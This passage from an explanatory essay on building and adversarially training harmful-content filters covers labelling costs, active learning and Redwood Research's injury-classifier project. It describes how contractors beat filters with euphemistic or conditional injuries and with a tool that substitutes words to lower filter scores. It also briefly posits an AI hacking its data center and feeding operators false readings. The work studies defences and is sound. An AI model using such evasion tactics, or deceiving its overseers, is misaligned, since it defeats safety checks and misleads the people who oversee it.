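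Cheap labels can also train good filters. In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues got better filters from 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels costing $28 than from 3,800 human labels costing $316, for three of the four base models they tried. But about 22% of the comments in their pool were hostile, and when failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments on news articles. Judged against human labels, it caught 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. About 1 comment in 13 was toxic, and 22% of the flags were correct. If only 1 comment in 10,000 had been toxic, the same error rates would mean that about 1 flag in 2,900 was correct. Human graders would also raise mostly false alarms if harm were that rare. Levi and colleagues report accuracy figures for professional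 reviewers which imply that the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless videos. At 1 harmful video in 10,000, that would mean roughly 200 false alarms for every real one. However, more than half of the videos in that test were risky, and the harmless ones may have been unusually hard to judge.

A developer can have a model screen the outputs so that people check only the ones it flags. Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the model catches 65% of failures and flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. At the prices for short comments, finding 100 failures would cost about $18,000, compared with $830,000 if people labelled every output. If the model flagged 18.8% of harmless outputs, the cost would rise to about $260,000, nearly all of it for human checks. Either way, people would never see the 35% of failures that the model misses.

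### Labelling near the threshold

In active learning, a developer chooses the outputs whose labels would improve the filter most, rather than labelling at random. In the simplest version, the filter scores a large pool of unlabelled outputs, and graders label those closest to the threshold. The developer still pays to generate and score the whole pool, but pays to label only the selected outputs.

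Active learning helps most in the hidden cutoff case from the previous section, where outputs are harmful whenever some quantity exceeds an unknown value. With random labels, getting the error rate down to ε takes about 1/ε labels. An active learner can sort the pool by that quantity, label the middle output, discard the half whose labels this determines, and repeat. This takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error rate of 1 in a million, that is 20 labels instead of about a million. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes such savings as known only in certain special cases.

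Wrong labels can destroy most of the savings. Suppose that even the best available filter disagrees with a share ν of the labels, and the developer wants a filter whose error rate is within ε of the best. The computer scientist Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that, for some distributions of data, every active learner needs on the order of

ν²/ε²

labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues raise this to dν²/ε², where d measures how complicated the available filters are. Their proof uses about d rare kinds of output on which the labels are close to a coin flip, with one answer only slightly more likely than the other. The lean is about ε/ν, and detecting a lean that small takes about (ν/ε)² labels. The learner can choose which kind of output to ask about, but it can't make any single answer more informative. If ν is 1% and ε is 1 in a million, the bound is on the order of 100 million labels for each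 kind.

Random labelling would need about 1/ν times as many labels, or a hundred times as many here. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that a saving of this kind is available for every class of filters. But with ν fixed, each tenfold reduction in ε takes a hundred times as many labels with either method.

Occasional slips by graders do much less damage. According to *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021), the large savings remain if each label is wrong independently with a probability safely below one half, and the best possible rule is among the available filters. A developer can then get the same output labelled several times and use the majority label. If the best possible rule isn't available, the large savings can disappear even when every label is correct.

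Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy also prove that the savings return if the filter may abstain on some outputs, with each abstention penalized slightly less than a random guess would be on average. The filter then doesn't have to learn which label is more likely when the two are almost equally likely. In a deployed system, abstaining could mean sending the output to a person or blocking it.

A more basic weakness of labelling near the threshold is that it won't find failures the filter scores as clearly harmless. Cheap labels from AI models may make such failures more common. In the TikTok study, filters trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their mistakes. The range was 11–30% for filters trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model.

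### Searching for rare categories

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader search that OpenAI used for its moderation filter. Only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. It labelled a mix of random material, material that scored above a threshold for a harmful category, and material that scored close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain.

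To test this, they started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three iterations. In each one, the current filter scored 500,000 pieces of real traffic, and graders labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the samples selected by the search were undesirable in some way, compared with 3.4% of random samples. Individual categories appeared 10 to 22 times as often in the selected samples as in the random ones, and training on the selected samples improved the filter more in every category. The 22-fold figure is for hateful threats, which made up only 0.03% of the random samples, or about two in 6,000. With so few examples, the true gain could be quite different.

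If each label found 20 times as many failures throughout, the 102 million labels in the opening calculation would fall to about 5 million. But Markov and colleagues counted all undesirable content, including what their filter already caught. The loop needs content the filter misses, and choosing high-scoring samples is a poor way to find it.

Hakimi and colleagues tested four active learning methods for choosing which comments to label, adding 50 labels in each of ten rounds, and none consistently beat random choice. But before the experiment, a language model had cut the collection from 277,902 comments to the 25,974 that seemed to be about immigration. If active learning helps mostly by concentrating rare material, this filtering may explain the result, because it had already done that.

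Google has reported a larger reduction, of up to 10,000 times, in the amount of training data needed. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes the method. A language model labels a large pool, clustering identifies areas where its harmful and harmless labels overlap, and experts label only those confusing cases. The model still has to process the whole pool, and if it labels an entire group of harmful outputs as harmless, there is no overlap to bring that group to the experts' attention.

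Another option is to generate rare examples. Markov and colleagues prompted a language model to write more examples of rare categories, had people label them, and saw a clear improvement. They also tried skipping the human labels and assuming each text matched its prompt. The filter got worse when they added twice as many of these texts as they had real labelled examples.

### Predicting where failures will occur

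In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a model to predict failures of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. The trained humanoid typically fell in only about 1 of 110,000 episodes, which gave a predictor too few failures to learn from. The researchers therefore used records from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell more often, to teach the predictor which starting positions were dangerous. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. In the median case, this took 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. For the car, it took 198 times fewer.

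Filter developers have similar records of what earlier versions of the filter missed. The method works if the current system fails in the same situations as its predecessors, only less often. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't enough if the new failures look nothing like the old ones. That is a serious concern for a loop that fixes whole failure modes, because it has already fixed the old failures. They also tried simply rerunning their systems from situations that had caused failures in training. This found no failures for one of the five humanoids, and for the cars, the few old situations that still applied caused none.

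The 3,100-fold figure covers only the episodes up to the first failure. With a perfect predictor, the fastest search would repeatedly try the most dangerous situation, but retraining needs many different failures. When the researchers estimated the overall failure rate, which requires covering every kind of failure, the improvement fell to 34-fold for the humanoid and 14-fold for the car.

The savings were smaller for language models. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark. They drew five responses to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate test. Qwen's share of unsafe responses was almost identical in both tests, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But of the 4,923 prompts that produced no failure in the first test, 790 produced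 at least one in the second. For Gemma, 214 of 5,610 such prompts did the same.

A predictor trained only on the five-draw results used the prompts' wording and meaning to rank those that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth, but still missed most of them. For Qwen, searching the top tenth reduces the number of responses needed to find each failing prompt from about 930 to about 370. In the opening calculation, a reduction of that size would allow little more than one extra halving.

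Ranking prompts by their similarity to the nearest prompts that had already failed is much simpler than training a predictor, and it worked nearly as well. For Qwen, this ranking found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random selection, compared with 2.54 times for the trained predictor. For Gemma, the figures were 1.68 and 1.87. Much of what the predictor learned may therefore be how similar a prompt is to known failures.

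Some of the hidden failures may be grading errors. The grader was a language model whose labels matched one researcher's on 80% of 200 responses. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 harmless responses at random, then with 150 responses drawn per prompt, about 3% of prompts that never produce a harmful response would appear to fail at least once. That is close to the 3.8% of prompts counted as Gemma's hidden failures.

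### Failures that a search can't reach

Even a free search saves little labelling unless it can reach almost all of the failures. Suppose it can reach only 90% of them. It lowers the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but getting from there to 1 in a million by random sampling still takes 99 million labels. That is only about 1% fewer than random sampling alone would need, because nearly all of the labels are needed in the last few rounds. To halve the number of labels, a free search would have to reach 99.8% of the failures.

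A developer doesn't know in advance what share of failures a search can find. Grading a random sample would reveal failures that the search missed, but finding each one would again take at least about 1/r labels. Combining different searches should help, since a predictor trained on past failures and a person trying to fool the filter are likely to overlook different failures. With human attackers, the developer pays for their time instead of for labels, and Ziegler and colleagues recorded how long their contractors took to find each failure.

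### When graders disagree

More labels don't help much if graders disagree about what counts as harmful. Hakimi and colleagues found that agreement among their crowdworkers was between 0.43 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed on over 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but on only 56–69% of comments about the most contested ones. One comment said "we take people as they are", with an emoji suggesting sarcasm, and ended with a German word for the national culture that immigrants are expected to adopt. The writer could have been mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate. Filters trained on human, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labels all chose the reading that most graders had rejected, with about 90% confidence.

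If 51% of all possible graders would call an output harmful, establishing that they are the majority takes on the order of 10,000 labels. The majority view also depends on who the graders are. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that crowdworkers' demographics influenced how they labelled harmful posts about US elections.

Model graders don't settle these cases either, though on some tasks they now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model matched human verdicts 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% between humans. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), models and people gave responses the same severity score 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than two people did. High agreement can be misleading when most items fall into one category. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model with experts on harmful counselling and found 78–87% agreement,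 but the score after correcting for chance was only 0.33–0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* also found that models agree with each other more than people do. But models can share the same mistake. In the TikTok study, all four model setups labelled 45 to 63 percentage points more of the comments about border control as hostile than people did. A filter trained on any setup's labels could learn to over-block the topic, and checking those labels against a second model would not have exposed the error.

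Disagreement over labels is especially common for adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a filter. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety filters, and agreed with the original label on only 72.5% of them. Among prompts originally labelled safe, they judged 18.7% of the adversarial ones harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. Collecting more labels under the same rules would reproduce many of these disagreements.

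Clearer questions can help more than extra labels. When Hakimi and colleagues first asked for a single overall judgment, agreement in their pilot was only 0.175. Agreement rose to the levels above when they asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to discuss disputed cases and rewrite the labelling instructions. This work takes skilled people's time, and changing the rules may mean relabelling old data.

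Active learning can make the problem worse because it tends to select outputs near the filter's threshold, and graders often disagree about those. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this "noise-seeking" behavior and offers an algorithm that avoids it by abstaining only when the two possible labels are almost equally likely to be correct.

Disputed cases also take up a growing share of the work as the loop removes clearer failures. Suppose graders split evenly on 1 output in 100,000. If clear failures fall from 1 in 1,000 outputs to 1 in a million, disputed outputs go from being a hundredth as common as clear failures to ten times as common. The developer could have the filter block every disputed output, and users would lose only 1 output in 100,000, but this is much less acceptable for subjects where disputes are common. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety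 Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. A model whose filter blocked every debatable answer about money would be of little use to someone asking about a pension, so the developer has to decide which of those answers count as harmful before another round of labelling can help.

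## The injury-filter experiment at Redwood Research

Researchers at Redwood Research chose physical injury as the harm for their test of the loop, partly because people agree much more readily on whether someone in a story gets hurt than on whether advice about a pension is harmful. They began in August 2021, at Paul Christiano's suggestion, and wanted a system that never wrote a story in which someone was injured. *Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) sets out a plan with two steps. The first was to train a filter so good that nobody could find a prompt on which resampling had a noticeable chance of producing an injury. The second was to train the generator on the filter's scores. The team's 2022 study covers only the first step.

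### The task and the models

The system received three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and had to write one more. It failed if the new sentence introduced an injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an existing injury was worse than the first three sentences suggested. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, and so did illness and death. Damage to skeletons and robots didn't count, so the labellers asked whether damage to vampires and the Terminator did.

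The generator was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team fine-tuned it on an archive of fan fiction but accidentally used only the first files in alphabetical order, many of which were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* puts the number of these stories at 4,300. When a character in a prompt had to give a name, the generator answered "Alex" about 70% of the time. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler conceded that the skewed data may have narrowed the range of injuries in the test. It may also have made the generator worse at writing, making its quality easier to match with a filter.

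The filter was DeBERTa V3, which has 304 million parameters, about a ninth of the generator's size. It read all four sentences, which the team called a snippet, and scored how likely the last sentence was to contain an injury. Injuries are rare even in fan fiction, so the team used hand-written rules to pick out violent passages for the first training set. One rule matched passages with the word "sliced" near a weapon and no mention of bread or other food. More than 100 people labelled snippets, though 25 of them did over 95% of the work. If a labeller was unsure, the team counted the snippet as injurious for training.

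In late September 2021, the filter still made some bad mistakes. It accepted a story in which a parent drops a baby while running, and another in which someone shoots at a man and the shot has "the effect that you'd expect".

### Three rounds of attacks

The team then ran three rounds, each with a different way of finding failures.

| Training data | Snippets | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
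| Initial stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Round 1: manual examples | 1,492 | 46% |
| Round 2: paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Round 3: tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that displayed the filter's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they thought it was injurious. Labellers then called only 46% of the submissions injurious.

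Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the contractors, reports that euphemisms and double negatives didn't get past the filter. The contractors had more success with stories that set a condition for avoiding an injury and then said nobody had met it. In one, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. They also succeeded with poetic language, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood.

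In the second round, the team used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite its existing examples with new names and details. People then labelled the rewrites that the filter accepted. Checking a rewrite is much quicker than inventing an attack, so this round produced eight times as many snippets as the first.

In the third round, contractors started with a snippet that described an injury and edited it until the filter accepted it. The web page they used highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score. Clicking on a word showed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score, and the contractor had to choose ones that kept the injury in the story.

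The team also tried to train a language model to write attacks, without much success. Its snippets had little variety, and many were harmless ones that a filter had wrongly blocked. Shlegeris argues that automatic attacks have a general limitation, because any automatic method that finds a filter's mistakes could also run in deployment as part of the filter. If a second model detects injuries that the first one misses, for example, the developer can use both. Once the filter includes everything the available models can contribute, finding more mistakes requires information from another source, which in this project was people. Ziegler told AXRP that the team had somewhat overstated this argument, because an automatic attacker could still suggest which snippets people should label next.

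To measure what each round added, Ziegler and colleagues compared a baseline filter trained only on the initial stories with three later filters, one trained after each round. They kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by removing a random initial snippet for every adversarial one they added. By the end, 11% of the set was adversarial. The comparison therefore measures whether adversarial snippets improve a filter more than the ordinary ones they replace, though a developer using this method in practice would keep both.

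### A strict threshold at little cost

The team made each filter as strict as it could without making the stories much worse. People compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and the team chose the strictest threshold at which it was confident that people would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, counting each tie as half a preference. The thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filters blocked any text they rated as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury.

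| Filter | Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets blocked | Wins against unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| After manual examples | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| After tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

A score of 50% would mean no loss of quality. The margins of error are about 0.7 points, so the final filter's score is consistent with no loss. But all four scores are slightly below 50%, and the paraphrase filter's margin just excludes 50%, so the filters may reduce quality by an amount too small to matter.

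Blocking a quarter of harmless text usually lowers quality much more than this. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so when the filter rejects a harmless sentence, the next draft is usually just as good. Ziegler expected a larger loss on tasks with less freedom, such as writing a story that must reach a particular ending. Shlegeris had pointed out early on that most fan fiction isn't fight scenes, which makes it easy for a filtered system to do well on random excerpts. A chatbot asked a specific medical question may have only one good answer, and generating another response won't help if the filter blocks it.

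### Attacks took twice as long

For the main test of adversarial robustness, contractors spent 14 days attacking the four filters at their strict thresholds. Each day, each contractor got a randomly chosen filter without knowing which one it was. Other people then checked that the successful attacks contained injuries.

With the rewriting tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to beat the baseline filter and 26 minutes to beat the final one. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, a 2.2-fold increase (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). Ziegler and colleagues give a threefold increase without the tool in the conference abstract. The three rounds together therefore roughly cancelled out the advantage that the tool gave attackers, and a contractor with the tool could still beat the final filter about twice an hour.

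The successful attacks also became somewhat milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each filter without knowing which filter each had gotten past. In the most severe attack on the baseline filter, a character turns out to have only one hand left. In the most severe attack on the final filter, a woman arrives in the afterlife and sees her father there, which implies that he has died. This is weak evidence, because there were only ten examples per filter and one rater, and the contractors had no reason to aim for severe injuries.

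### The residual rate on ordinary stories

The team measured ordinary failures on 100,033 new snippets, chosen without favoring violent ones. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious snippets, or 2.45%. The baseline missed 2 of them, a false negative rate of 0.082%, and blocked 25.5% of the harmless ones. Putting these figures into the residual-rate formula gives

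r = 0.0000200 / (0.0000200 + 0.727) ≈ 0.0000275

or about 1 in 36,000. The unfiltered generator injured someone in about 1 snippet in 41, so the baseline had already cut the rate almost 900-fold. All of that came from ordinary training and a strict threshold, before the first round of attacks.

Ziegler and colleagues also made their own estimates, giving extra weight to prompts on which the filter rejected many drafts. These come to about 1 in 33,000 for the baseline and 1 in 45,000 for the final filter. Both filters missed two snippets, but the final filter's estimate is lower because its misses happened to be on prompts with fewer rejected drafts.

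Two misses are too few to measure a rate precisely. The average over many such tests could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 misses, which for the baseline means a residual rate between about 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10,000. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because a single bad prompt can greatly change the estimate. If the filter had missed an injury on a prompt where it accepts only 1 draft in 100, that miss would have counted a hundred times and raised the estimate to about 1 in 1,000.

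The difference between two misses and three means even less. A filter that misses an average of two snippets per test will miss none in about 14% of tests and three or more in about 32%. The test could also have failed to detect a real improvement. If the three rounds had halved the average from two to one, the final filter would still have had a 26% chance of missing two or more.

With so few misses, the result also depends on how people label individual snippets. Only four different snippets got past any of the filters, and the researchers considered just one of them clearly injurious. It implied that someone called Alex had died, and the baseline missed it while the final filter caught it. The final filter missed two others. One said that a character called Logan hadn't looked so good last time, which might mean that he was injured, ill or drunk, and the other mentioned a past life, which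 technically implies a death. If only clear injuries count, the baseline has one miss and the final filter has none, but that difference could easily be chance too. Labellers disagreed on 391 of the test snippets, while the baseline and the final filter missed two each. The labellers also had to answer yes or no to every snippet, because a miscommunication had removed the "Unsure" option.

The evidence is better at looser thresholds, where the filters miss more and chance matters less. The team compared the four filters at 20 thresholds from 0.01% to 10% and saw no meaningful difference on ordinary stories. So the attack rounds probably did little to lower the average-case failure rate, though they may have reduced it modestly at the strict threshold.

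According to Surge AI, the project was aiming for about 99.999% reliability. The final filter caught 99.92% of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test. Even if it had caught all of them, the test would have been far too small to confirm the target, since a filter that reliable would miss only 0.02 of them on average.

### The remaining failures were mostly old

To see whether retraining had created new failure modes, Ziegler and colleagues ran the rewrites that had got past each filter through the other three. The final filter caught most of the rewrites that had got past earlier filters. The rewrites that got past the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones.

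If retraining had created many new failure modes, some of the attacks that beat the final filter should have exploited them, and the baseline should have caught those attacks. The baseline mostly missed the attacks that beat the final filter, so the remaining failures were largely ones that it already had and that three rounds of retraining hadn't fixed. This suggests that δ, the rate of new failures per round in the formula δ/d for the floor on the failure rate, was small. Over-blocking didn't increase, so it doesn't explain why the final filter was harder to beat.

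However, Ziegler told AXRP that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies, so they would have found only the new failure modes that those strategies happened to expose. The result is reassuring about the kinds of attack they tried but provides little evidence about others.

### The team's reassessment

In September 2022 the team published a much less favorable account of the project, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), which Ziegler posted under a username. It says the first announcement had been too positive and that the project "fell well short" of its aim. Random sampling still found failures, and the three rounds hadn't reduced their rate.

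Blatant failures also remained. Nate Thomas, another member of the team, used the rewriting tool to write a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he "died instantly". The sentence then runs on into unrelated words about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The filter scored the snippet at 0.10%, below the threshold of 0.18%. Finding it took about 40 minutes. The study itself contains a very similar example, with an exploding heart, that took a researcher about an hour to find.

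Contractors rarely found anything so blatant because the team had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury faint. One typical attack only hints that somebody slit a throat the day before. The filter therefore trained mostly on borderline injuries, and dmz finds it unsurprising that the worst failures remained. Paying contractors for severity might have produced more useful examples.

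A follow-up analysis showed that the filter had learned little from the attacks. With the threshold at 50% instead of 0.18%, it classified more than 99% of a held-out set of rewrites as harmless, although labellers had called about two-thirds of them injurious. This is consistent with its better results at the strict threshold, where a score of 1% is enough to block a snippet. Retraining seems to have slightly raised the filter's scores for the rewrites without enabling it to recognize the injuries in them. The team attributed this to the filter's small size and the small number of examples, about 6,000. In informal trials, training it on the adversarial examples three to five times as often made almost no difference.

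Another reason for doubt, suggested in the reassessment, is that the filter may have learned to flag the style of the rewrites, which are full of odd word choices from the tool's suggestions. This would explain why attacks took longer and why the final filter caught so many old ones, even if it had become no better at spotting injuries in normal prose. If the filter learned only this style, that would also explain why the team found no improvement on ordinary stories.

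More frequent retraining might have helped with this. The team updated the filter only once while contractors were using the final tool, so contractors could keep repeating tactics that worked. If the team had retrained after each of many small batches, as another group did in a 20-round experiment on a language task, each tactic would soon have stopped working. Contractors would eventually have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories, so the filter could no longer have relied on style.

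Using different thresholds may also have wasted some effort. During training, a snippet counted as a successful attack if it scored below 5%, but the finished filters blocked anything that scored above about 0.2%. The contractors probably spent some of their time on snippets that the finished system would have blocked.

### How much the study tells us about the loop

The team doesn't regard the project as a clear negative result, since its own poor choices could explain the outcome. It concludes only that developers who are making many mistakes shouldn't expect to achieve robustness easily. That seems fair for adversarial robustness. The team ran three different kinds of attack once each, so the results contain no trend to show whether more rounds would have helped. A single doubling of attack time also doesn't show whether the next doubling would take less or more effort.

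The study gives more evidence about where the failures used for retraining should come from. Replacing 11% of the ordinary training data with attacks didn't noticeably change the filter's performance on ordinary stories. Ziegler told AXRP that in hindsight this wasn't surprising, because the attacks didn't look like ordinary stories.

Collecting ordinary failures for retraining would have been extremely slow. At 1 failure in 36,000, finding 100 of them takes about 3.6 million labels, or 5,000 hours of reading at five seconds per label. Contractors with the rewriting tool could produce 100 attacks on the baseline in about 22 hours, but training on such attacks did little for the average-case rate. The team had no practical way to collect enough of the ordinary failures that might have lowered it.

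The team's other main regret was its choice of task. Many of the filter's failures were comprehension errors, in which it missed that a sentence implied an injury. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes with or without the loop. The researchers were more worried about future systems that cause harm through skill, such as an AI that hacks the data center it runs in and feeds its operators false readings. Avoiding that kind of harm might be easier to learn, because the system only has to refrain from doing something difficult. To study that kind of harm, they would have counted only vividly described injuries and trained the generator itself. Ziegler also wished they had trained the filter on a wider definition of injury than the one they tested it on, to leave a margin of safety.

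These objections matter less for filters on today's products. Such a filter has to catch harmful text whether the generator produced it skillfully or by accident, so failures caused by misunderstanding still count.

### Larger models and cheaper labels

Even at the time, larger models could understand some of the sentences that defeated the filter. In one early failure, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and in the next sentence a few "were successful". Shlegeris found that smaller models continued the story as if Fil were unharmed, while the largest version of GPT-3 understood what had happened.

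In a comment on the reassessment, Quintin Pope describes giving GPT-3 the snippet with the exploding eyes. The model answered wrongly when asked directly and correctly when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that another model's success was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted the Redwood filter, and that what mattered was how easily someone with the same tools could beat the new model. Pope answered that GPT-3 had made the same mistake until it reasoned step by step, which suggests that the reasoning had helped. Neither tested how long a new attack would take. The rewriting tool would also have needed modifying, since it depends on a score that changes slightly with each word, and a model that reasons and then answers yes or no doesn't directly provide one.

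Ziegler and colleagues expected larger filters to perform much better but to leave developers in essentially the same position, because even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand. That argument is probably weaker now, at least for four-sentence stories. But attackers still get through much stronger filters, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Anthropic's filters.

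Redwood did not follow the experiment with a larger version. According to dmz, the changes involved would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the team expected to learn faster from simple tasks that a computer could grade. The team also worked on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, in which an attacker can describe a kind of input that would cause a failure rather than writing one. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that this work "didn't go anywhere".

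Anyone repeating the experiment now could afford to look for ordinary failures. Hakimi and colleagues paid a tenth of a cent per label for GPT-5.2. At that price, 3.6 million labels would cost about $3,600. If the model wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless snippets, having people check all of its flags would cost about $300 more.

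## Experiments that ran many rounds

Redwood tried each of its three kinds of attack only once. Other researchers have repeated one kind of attack over many rounds and recorded how quickly it stopped working. Early rounds usually helped far more than later ones, and the defenses tended to improve less against other attackers than against those used in training.

### Human attackers and an offensive-language filter

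In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues repeatedly tested and retrained a filter for offensive messages. They trained the first version on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that the filter would accept but nobody should send "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries per point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the filter and started the next round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the newest filter and the original one.

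| Round | Average score out of 5 | Messages that got past the filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18.3% |

The first retraining cut the workers' success rate by 58% and the second by 41%. A smaller second reduction is what one would expect if retraining removes the easiest failures first, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend.

The workers also changed what they wrote, moving from profanity to negation, figures of speech and insults that depend on knowing something about the world. When the researchers asked for offensive messages with no filter to beat, 18.2% of the messages contained profanity. In the third round of attacks only 1.2% did, and the word "not" appeared more than three times as often as in the messages written with no filter to beat.

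These later attacks were harder to learn from. Dinan and colleagues measured each filter with an F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages it catches with the share of its flags that are correct (100 is perfect). They tested each filter on held-out attacks from the round it had just trained on, and the scores fell from 71.8 after the first round to 64.4 after the second and 59.9 after the third.

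For comparison, the researchers trained another filter on 3,000 of the ordinary offensive messages. It did much worse than the filter trained on attacks when tested on the attacks from all three rounds (41.8 versus 67.6), but better on ordinary offensive messages (88.0 versus 83.7). Redwood had also seen gains against attacks but not on ordinary text.

The researchers then had workers read part of a conversation and continue it offensively, against a filter that had trained on all three rounds. The workers' average score went back up to 2.89. The filter saw only the reply, and a reply like "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" More rounds of single messages couldn't have fixed that. A new filter that could see the earlier conversation scored 66.4 on these attacks, compared with 59.0 for the same design without it.

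It's hard to say how large the setback was. Dinan and colleagues also report that 76.8% of the messages in this last round got past both filters. With two tries per point, that rate would normally give a score of about 4.7, and they don't explain the mismatch.

### Twenty rounds of a reading task

Three rounds may be too few to judge the method. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on a task with no harmful content, in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. The study used only ten paragraphs so that a model could improve quickly and a few weeks of work would imitate years of data collection on a larger scale. In each round, which took about a day, crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences, other workers checked the labels, and writers earned a bonus for each valid sentence that fooled the model.

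The researchers ran three versions of this procedure at once, with different workers in each. In one, workers wrote sentences with no model to fool. In another, they faced the same model in all 20 rounds. In the third, the dynamic version, the researchers retrained the model after every round on all the data collected so far.

The team and other researchers wrote about 1,000 test sentences to compare the results, without trying to fool any particular model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. Then its progress slowed, and the models trained on adversarial data overtook it. By round 20, the model trained on dynamic data was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the ordinary version.

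Anyone who had stopped after three rounds would have drawn the opposite conclusion, and both Dinan's team and Redwood stopped after three. The rounds aren't equivalent, though. Redwood's paraphrasing round alone produced more examples than all 20 rounds of Wallace's dynamic version, but Redwood did not retrain often.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the late advantage to variety. The dynamic sentences had a wider vocabulary, and their grammar became more complex as the model improved. They also contained fewer accidental clues to the correct label. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, guessed 69.7% of the labels correctly in the dynamic data, compared with 75.4% in the ordinary data. A small set of varied, difficult examples may be hard to learn from, which would explain the slow start.

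Retraining after every round accounts for only part of the gain. Workers who faced the unchanging model fooled it about as often at the end as at the beginning, but their sentences produced a better final model than ordinary sentences did. The dynamic sentences, written against a model that was retrained after every round, produced a better one still, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. Each dynamic sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, mostly because it took longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues still consider the dynamic sentences better value, because a few of them improved the model more than many ordinary ones did.

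The team stopped at 20 rounds because scores on its validation data, a set of held-out sentences, had begun to level off. Even after about 700 training examples per paragraph, the best model was wrong on 15.6% of the test sentences, more than twice the human error rate of 6.8%.

Part of the remaining error came from the model itself. A newer model trained on the same sentences reached 85.8% with the dynamic data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. Switching to the newer model with ordinary data therefore achieved nearly as much as 20 rounds of adversarial collection did for the old one. The advantage of dynamic data also shrank with the newer model, from 26% fewer errors to about 16%.

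The final models from all three versions scored about the same as the starting model on two standard test sets that used other passages. A filter that improved in this way would get better only at the topics its testers had worked on.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

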